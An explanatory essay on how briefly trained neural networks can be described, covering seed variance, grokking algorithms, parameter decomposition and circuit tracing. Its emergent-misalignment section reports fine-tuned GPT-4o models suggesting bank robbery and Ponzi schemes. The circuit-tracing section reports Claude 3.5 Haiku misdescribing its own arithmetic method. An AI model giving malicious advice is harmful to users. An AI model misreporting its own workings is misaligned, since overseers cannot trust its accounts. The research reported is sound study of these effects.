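Rule 15 is easy because the flips cancel out in pairs. After 48 steps, each cell has the starting value from 48 places to its left, apart from any effects at the edges. Rules 30 and 54 differ only in which cell's value gets flipped, but rule 30's results look random, while rule 54's have a lot of learnable structure. The length of a rule therefore doesn't predict how learnable its results are.

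These measurements come from the models' training curves. If the loss keeps falling for a long time, the model is still finding structure, so the area between the curve and its final level gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues say this simple version isn't rigorous, and they also use a stricter but slower one. A high value means the data contain a lot to learn, but it doesn't show whether a person could read what the model learned.

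### What people can predict from the recipe

A short program that takes a long time to run could still be a good description if people could predict its result without running it. People can do this for some properties of networks.

Scaling laws are the best-known example. Simon and colleagues describe how, within a family of architectures, the loss on new data falls smoothly with the amount of compute, the amount of data and the size of the network. For compute, the relationship has the form

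loss ≈ a × compute^(−b)

If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would reduce the loss by about 11%. Engineers can therefore measure the trend on small networks and use it to plan large ones. However, nobody can yet reliably calculate b from the data and architecture alone, so someone has to train the small networks first.

Theory also predicts some details of training. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction looks like a bowl with curvature c. With a learning rate of η, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If c is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. When networks train on all their data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises until it is close to 2/η and then stays there. With a learning rate of 0.02, that would be about 100. Researchers can explain why the curvature stops rising at this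 value, but they can't fully explain why it rises.

Another success nearly passes Ierusalem and Senin's test. The best learning rate usually changes with a network's width, but theorists worked out how to scale the starting weights and training steps so that the best rate stays nearly the same. Engineers can now find a good learning rate on a narrow network and use it for a much wider one.

The predictions most relevant to what a network learns concern its bias towards simple functions. Under certain assumptions, theorists can show that networks whose layers only multiply and add learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. So if all the orange objects in a set of training pictures are basketballs, one might guess before training that the network will rely on colour before it learns about seams. But that guess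 requires knowing about the pictures as well as the code, and no agreed definition of "simple" settles every case.

Different training code can also lead to the same result. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same random noise. This suggests that the data can matter more than the details of the code.

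Simon and colleagues expect a future theory to predict mainly averages and other summary statistics. They compare this to describing a gas by its temperature and pressure without following every atom. They also say the theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. A network that labels pumpkins as basketballs may have almost the same average loss as one that doesn't, so the average may not reveal this error to someone who wants to know where the network will fail. Lillicrap and Kording doubt the comparison with gases for a similar reason. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable, but each cell in a brain may be unique.

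### One recipe, a hundred different networks

If the training recipe were a sufficient description, two networks trained with the same recipe should behave alike. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested this by fine-tuning 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer.

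On new sentences of the same kind as the training data, the copies' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs in which the subject and object were swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would give 50% on this test, but the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

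The worst copies seem to have learned that a sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. This shortcut usually works on the training data, so it barely lowers a copy's score on the ordinary test. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many end points that fit the data about equally well, and that small random differences decide which one a network reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. The copies that used the shortcut and those that used grammar lay in separate basins, or low regions of the loss.

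Formally, the seed is part of the recipe, so these were 100 different recipes. But nobody can tell by looking at a seed whether the network will learn grammar. To find out, people have to train the network and think to test it on sentences with the subject and object swapped.

Some differences between runs don't matter because they come from the chance choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimate fell to 0.21 points after correcting for this effect. For the larger model, the correction only reduced it from 2.24 points to 2.08. So the choice of test examples explains most of the variation between the small models, but very little of it between the large ones.

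Training a language model from scratch seems to be more consistent. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 new training runs, with nine seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most runs developed in very similar ways, with a few outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much models with different seeds disagreed about the next word. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged. All but the smaller ones then slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. The models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones.

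These results suggest that seeds may matter less for large models, at least on ordinary text. But McCoy's copies of BERT also agreed on ordinary text, so this doesn't rule out large differences on unusual inputs. Seeds still matter in recent work on fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) initially compared recipes as if each would get the same score every time. Repeating a recipe with new seeds showed that the variation from training was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that people usually report.

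### An unforeseen result of fine-tuning

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, fine-tuned GPT-4o on one subject at a time, and tested each model with 44 questions. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. Models without safety training also became misaligned, so the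 loss of safety training can't fully explain the effect.

The researchers knew the fine-tuning code and every example in the new data, but the behaviour still surprised them. Wang and colleagues explain that people would describe the training task and its result differently, for example as "producing insecure code" and "being generally evil".

To find a cause, the researchers compared the model's internal values before and after fine-tuning. They used a tool that breaks these values down into about 2.1 million features, and found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and reducing it in the misaligned models decreased the bad behaviour. They suggest that the model had learned many personas from its original training text. Strengthening a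 malicious persona lowers the training loss by making bad advice about cars more likely, but it also brings out the persona's other habits.

This explanation led to a useful warning sign. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data were bad, even though the model still scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% to 75% of the data were bad, depending on the subject. Fine-tuning on just 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%.

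In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that matched the features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. If the features came from stories like these, the information needed to explain the surprise was in the original training text, which is part of the recipe but not of its 100 lines of code.

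In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules. They hoped one would teach the model the bad advice without the wider misbehaviour, but none gave a clearly better result at a similar training loss.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from similar examples. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the model's embedding of each test question and the average embedding of the fine-tuning prompts. The closer a question was to that average, the more malicious the answers became after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 without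 fine-tuning. Prompting a model to play an evil character did not produce the same pattern, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that fine-tuning does something different.

The correlation probably makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer that gave the best result, though many other layers showed the same trend. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from the model's internal values before fine-tuning, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation.

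Still, these results make the effect much less mysterious. The explanation resembles nearest neighbours, since the model's answers change most on the questions most similar to the training data. But the measure of similarity comes from the model's own embeddings, so making the prediction requires a trained network. The format of the training data also matters, not just its subject. When Li and colleagues rewrote fine-tuning data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% although the content was the same.

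### Why k-NN doesn't have the same problem

A k-NN model can store countless facts about the world and still be easier to understand than a neural network, because it only copies its data. A neural network's training code runs a long computation to produce the finished model, and people have to discover the results.

k-NN also has no random seed. Unless the method breaks ties at random, two people who give it the same examples, k and distance measure get the same model, even if they enter the examples in a different order. A hundred such models trained on McCoy's sentence pairs would therefore all make the same mistakes.

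A k-NN prediction may take as much computation as a minimax search, but each distance is computed independently, so a person can check the closest examples without working through the rest. In minimax, the value of a move depends on the values of the replies, which depend on the replies to those. Training a neural network is similarly hard to check in parts, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

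But if the distances come from a neural network's embeddings, the seed matters again, because training with a different seed might give different nearest neighbours.

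## Can the algorithm a network has learned be written down briefly?

Researchers can't tell from the training code what algorithm a network has learned, so they look for it in the trained weights. They have come closest to finding one in small networks that do clock arithmetic, a task on which both neural networks and kernel machines suddenly succeed after failing for a long time.

### Adding numbers by turning dials

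In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and after about 10,000 passes through this training set it also answered nearly all the other sums correctly. The researchers then worked out its method from the weights.

The network turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles and gives the answer whose angle matches the total. On a clock with seven hours, for example, each hour is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. They add up to about 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9. That is the position of 2, which is the right answer because 5 + 4 = 9, and 9 is the same as 2 on this clock.

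The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, the coordinates of a point on a circle, so it can't add the angles directly. It uses two identities from school trigonometry instead:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The angle for 5 has a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97, and the angle for 4 has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of −0.43. Putting these into the identities gives −0.22 and 0.97, the cosine and sine of the angle for 2. The network then scores each possible answer as cos(A + B − C), where C is that answer's angle. The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others.

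On a clock with 113 hours, the answer next to the right one is only 3.2 degrees away and scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several dials that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores. On the seven-hour clock, for example, a second dial could turn two sevenths of a circle per hour.

| Possible answer to 5 + 4 | First dial | Second dial | Total |
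|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

The second dial widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.6. The trained network used five dials. Each is a circle divided into 113 equal parts, and one hour covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of those parts, depending on the dial. If all five dials counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answers next to it would score about −2.

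Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network's scores for every possible answer to every pair of inputs. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in those scores. Replacing the scores with this weighted sum reduced the loss on new addition problems from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part it left out was probably largely noise. Removing the five cosines' frequencies from the network reduced it to guessing, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

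### A pizza instead of a clock

A very similar network may use a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add on a 59-hour clock. One, a standard transformer, used the method above, which they call the Clock. In another, they kept the attention constant. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each position in a transformer's input draws on the others. That network also placed the numbers on circles, but then averaged the two points, which gives a point inside the circle.

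This works because pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network only has to identify the line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. The method works poorly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8, 10 and 12.

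Zhong and colleagues could therefore predict where the network would fail. When they left it with one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for pairs of numbers that differed by certain amounts. With three circles it rose to 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. After they isolated a circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The Clock formula would have fitted this network fairly well but been wrong about where it fails.

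Other networks in the study ran several imperfect pizzas at once or used more complicated methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, neurons on each dial respond to a group of answers spaced around the clock, and the right answer is where the groups overlap. The theory predicts that the number of dials needs to grow only with the logarithm of the clock's size, and McCracken and colleagues found this in trained networks.

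The two accounts are compatible. The abstract algorithm covers more networks, but a person needs the Pizza version to know that the network has difficulty adding two numbers that lie opposite each other on the circle.

### Multiplication in the wrong language

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a transformer trained to multiply on a 113-hour clock uses only a few frequencies when analysed with a mathematical tool suited to multiplication. Researchers had previously used the corresponding tool for addition, which made such networks appear to use every frequency at once and so to have no such tidy method.

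It multiplies by adding, as people once did with tables of logarithms. On a seven-hour clock, every number except 0 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result on the clock | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 4 on a seven-hour clock, write them as powers of 3, which are 3² and 3⁴, and add the powers. The total is 6, which wraps round to 0 because there are only six distinct powers, and 3⁰ is 1. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 8 is 1 on this clock. A network can thus have a short description that people miss because they are using the wrong terms, so a failed search is weak evidence that none exists.

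### Counting an explanation in bits

Mathematicians understood clock arithmetic long before networks learned it, so researchers had a known method to compare with the weights. For most of what a language model does, they have no such method and need another way to choose between descriptions. One candidate is the minimum description length principle, which is to choose the description that takes the fewest bits to state. ARC has applied a related idea, called surprise accounting, to very small networks.

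Sparse autoencoders were an early test case for short descriptions. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of patterns and describes each internal state of a network as a sum of a few of them. Using as few patterns as possible doesn't guarantee a useful description, because a dictionary with a separate entry for every state would need only one at a time and explain nothing. Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed in 2024 to count bits instead, so that enlarging the dictionary adds bits to the description. On images of handwritten digits, the best dictionary by this measure contained pen strokes, and it did better than dictionaries of whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

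A good explanation of a network's algorithm has to be more than short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a zip file doesn't obviously help anyone understand the original. They also want each step of an explanation to match what happens inside the network, because two different algorithms can give the same outputs.

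### Splitting the weights into parts

A dictionary of a network's internal states describes the results of its calculations but not the calculations themselves. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore split up the network's weights. They assume that a network uses only a few of its mechanisms on any one input. If it has learned that the sky is blue, the parameters that store this fact may be scattered over many layers, but removing them should not affect its answer to a question about football.

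Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), looks for components that add up to the network's weights. It also tries to minimise the number of bits needed to describe the components that matter for each input:

bits = sum over the active components of (log₂ C + α × rank)

Here C is the number of components, so log₂ C is the number of bits needed to name one of them. The rank measures how complicated a component is. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, detects one pattern and writes one pattern in response. α is the number of bits used for each unit of rank.

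Suppose there are 1,024 components and α is 8. Naming a component takes 10 bits, and each unit of rank adds 8, so an input that uses five rank-one components needs 5 × 18 = 90 bits. Listing a strength for every component would take 8,192 bits. If two of the five are always active together, merging them into one component of rank two reduces their share from 36 bits to 26. Researchers have to choose α, and their choice affects the result. If α were zero, higher rank would add no bits, and everything would merge back into the original network.

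Gradient descent can't minimise this formula directly, so Braun and colleagues used smoother substitutes. APD found the right components in three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. But each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and the method worked only with carefully chosen settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the memory needed by using rank-one pieces of single matrices as components. They also trained a small function to predict which pieces the network uses for a given input, and tested its predictions by shrinking the other pieces by random amounts. The new method recovered the known mechanisms in harder toy networks.

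The designers of a toy network can check whether a decomposition of it is correct. An ordinary network may not have a single correct decomposition. Sharkey told Daniel Filan in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP that he was undecided, and that perhaps there are only better and worse descriptions, of which people prefer the shortest and simplest.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 main weight matrices into rank-one pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 of these pieces for each token.

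A decomposition could have a separate component for every training text, each built only to give the model's output on that text. Every text would then need just one component, but the decomposition would be a giant lookup table unrelated to how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues exclude this by requiring the output to stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unneeded components is partly or wholly present. Since nobody can try every combination, an adversary searches during training for the ones that change the output most.

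Researchers compared losses to measure how much of the model's behaviour the pieces account for. They also found the point in its original training at which the model had the same loss.

| Pieces present | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |
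| Only pieces with predicted importance above one half | 3.02 | 8% |

The figures in the last column look worse than the losses because models improve slowly late in training. The measure is still demanding and useful, and few researchers report it. In an earlier test, replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million patterns gave a figure of 10%, though comparisons between different models are rough.

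The pieces are less independent than intended. After 20 steps of searching, the adversary could disturb the model's predictions only moderately by changing unneeded pieces, but after 160 steps it could wreck them. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance is necessary, because an adversary can exploit combinations that would almost never arise in practice, but they say they don't know how much is enough.

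One example shows how much a short description can omit. When the model reads "< u , v", it predicts a closing angle bracket. A description with 14 pieces reproduces this prediction, and a person can follow the main route that information about the opening bracket takes to the output. But the description fails completely when the adversary can vary the parts left out. For the same prompt cut off after "u", a description chosen to withstand the adversary had 162 pieces. These descriptions also show only which parts influence which, so nobody could use one to calculate the model's output without the model.

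People can use these pieces to change the model on purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that was active at the start of emoticons and edited it by hand, which made the model complete them as surprised faces, such as ":o". However, ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and the researchers had picked a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces.

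The method keeps the description of each token fairly short, but understanding the whole model would still require learning what 10,000 pieces do and how they interact. Even one token involves 205 pieces, compared with three neighbours in a k-NN model. Bushnaq and colleagues add that few and simple weights are only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, which is what they want, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a computation is.

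### Proofs that shrink with understanding

A stricter test is to prove how well a network performs. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues did this in 2024 for small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. Running a network on every possible list proves its accuracy, but the proof is long, because there are about 17 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. If we know that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it, we can check those two facts in the weights and skip most of the lists.

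"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tests 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on a small transformer's accuracy, and finds that shorter proofs seem to require more understanding of the network. Among short proofs, those based on a more accurate account of the mechanism guarantee a higher accuracy. This makes the idea that understanding is compression precise, because a vague or mistaken explanation leads to a long proof or a weak guarantee.

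The trouble comes from small irregularities in the weights that belong to no mechanism. A proof has to assume that they all do as much harm as possible, and these worst cases add up from step to step until the guarantee is worthless. Even for the networks that do clock arithmetic, the field's clearest success, researchers could not at first find a short proof for the layer that combines the two numbers. Chun Hei Yip, Agrawal and colleagues filled this gap later in 2024 by finding that in Pizza networks the layer approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle.

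### Tracing circuits in larger models

Researchers who study larger language models usually accept weaker evidence. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model, arrived at particular answers. They trained a replacement for its feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. The replacement uses patterns that people can often label, and the researchers graphed how these patterns influence one another on a given prompt.

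When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, patterns for Texas became active first and then led to "Austin". When the researchers swapped in patterns for California, the model answered "Sacramento". To add 36 and 59, it used one route to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to get the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it gave a short but incorrect description of its algorithm, the school method of carrying the 1.

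The team reported that its method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For a smaller model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original about half the time. The graphs also take attention as given, so they don't explain why the model attended where it did. Each graph covers a single prompt, which makes it closer to a list of neighbours for one k-NN prediction than to a description of k-NN itself.

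Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read. Later in 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything that a given task didn't need. The remaining parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. One model had learned to close a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. To do this, one neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and an attention step copied the result to the end of the string.

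A person can understand that algorithm completely and write it down in a sentence. But models with so few connections need far more computation than ordinary models to reach the same ability, and the team had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### A short procedure and a long table?

If Lillicrap and Kording are right that trained networks are complicated because the world is full of facts, a language model might consist of a fairly short procedure for handling language and a huge table of facts. People wouldn't need to read the whole table to understand how the model works, just as they don't need to read all the data in a k-NN model.

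A small network can hold both memorised answers and a general method in one set of weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a network that does clock addition as containing two circuits, one that memorises the training sums and one that uses the trigonometric method. Nanda and colleagues found that memorisation comes first, the general method then develops alongside it, and the pressure towards small weights finally removes the memorised answers. Losing them does no harm because the network can calculate them. A language model can't calculate someone's date of birth, so it has to memorise such facts or look them up in an external store.

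The feed-forward layers are the likeliest place for the table. In its simplest form, such a layer computes

output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ

Here x is the internal state at one position in the text, and f is the simple function each neuron applies. Each kᵢ is a list of weights that responds to certain states, and vᵢ is what the layer adds when it does. The formula looks a lot like the weighted vote of stored texts in the nearest-neighbour language model.

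Mor Geva and colleagues tested the comparison in 2020 on a 16-layer language model. They took a sample of entries and asked people to look at the training texts that activated each one most. People could usually find something the texts had in common, such as the last word in the lower layers or a topic in the upper ones. In the upper layers, the vᵢ also tended to favour words that had followed those texts.

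But an entry is harder to interpret than a neighbour in k-NN. People found more than three different patterns per entry on average, and hundreds of entries were active at once in each layer. In at least two thirds of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single entry, whereas in k-NN the winning label must belong to at least one of the neighbours.

Kevin Meng and colleagues found causal evidence too. In 2022, they scrambled the part of a model's input that named the subject of a fact, then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Restoring states in the middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a strong effect. The researchers could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing the weights of one such layer. That doesn't prove the layer had stored the fact. In 2023,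 Peter Hase and colleagues found that this kind of tracing was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit, and that edits often worked well in layers where the tracing had found little effect.

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to read part of the table directly by studying how a model with 2.8 billion parameters looks up which sport an athlete plays. They narrowed the lookup down to a few early feed-forward layers, which turn the tokens of a name into a state from which the sport is easy to read. They could not explain how the neurons in those layers do this, and they think there may be no intermediate steps to find. Most athletes' names don't reveal their sport, so there is no simpler rule for the network to follow, and it can spread the memorised pairs over its neurons in any way that works.

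If this is right, the shortest description of that part of the network would be a list of the facts themselves, such as which sport each player plays. People could write this list by questioning the model, without examining its internals. But they still couldn't trace an answer to the entry that produced it and correct that entry without disturbing others, which is what makes k-NN's table useful. They would also need to know which players the model has no entry for, because it may guess those players' sports from the sound of their names.

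### Explanatory optimism and spaghetti code

Most of this research assumes that there is something understandable to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that has learned to generalise, up to some level of complexity. The weak form limits this to most of the important behaviour. To reach this understanding, people may use notes, tools and as much time as they need.

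The principle would fail if networks depended on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which play a part in the computation but which nobody could translate into human terms. They don't argue that the principle is true, but offer it as a conjecture that the field needs, and ask others to define its terms and try to prove or refute it. They took their inspiration from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs, given enough time and memory. But a person can carry out a network's multiplications without understanding it, so the principle is interesting only if short explanations exist, and the analogy with computers gives no reason to think they do.

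Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, expected that if people trained a human-level AI purely for ability and then tried to rewrite it as readable code, they would find too many modules and interactions for any team to understand. The result would be "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", the superintelligence being the training process. This objection doesn't depend on the AI using alien concepts, because the whole could be too tangled to follow even if each module were perfectly clear.

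Defenders of the mechanistic approach have replied that training could be steered towards simpler solutions, and that the lack of a proven way to do so meant little when hardly anyone had tried. OpenAI's networks with few connections are one such attempt. Their circuits are much smaller, which partly supports the reply, but training them takes so much computation that a developer interested only in ability, the kind Dai's prediction was about, would not do it.

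Some people also expect intelligence to have a fairly simple mathematical core, comparable to probability theory. Even if it does, finding that core may not help. Simple theories of ideal reasoning already exist, but they require impossible amounts of computation, so most of a real system may consist of the shortcuts that make it fast. However, shortcuts can have a clear structure of their own. Quicksort, a standard way to put a list in order, is much faster than comparing every pair of items, and students learn it in an afternoon. People also need to understand only the systems they build, not every possible one.

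Clock arithmetic supports the optimists, because networks found an efficient method that nobody had given them, and people could read it. But the case is unusually favourable, since the networks had no facts to memorise and researchers could draw on centuries of mathematics. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart looks more like what Dai described, since even closing a bracket involved over a hundred interacting pieces. Better methods may find a simpler account of those pieces, as happened with multiplication.

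How many of a network's small interactions matter depends on the precision a person needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying from the field that nobody can interpret a neural network, only interpret it "at a given scale of precision". Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can ignore many small interactions, but someone who wants to know where it will fail may not be able to. For example, the Clock formula also explained 75% of the Pizza network, but the network's trouble with opposite numbers was in the other 25%.
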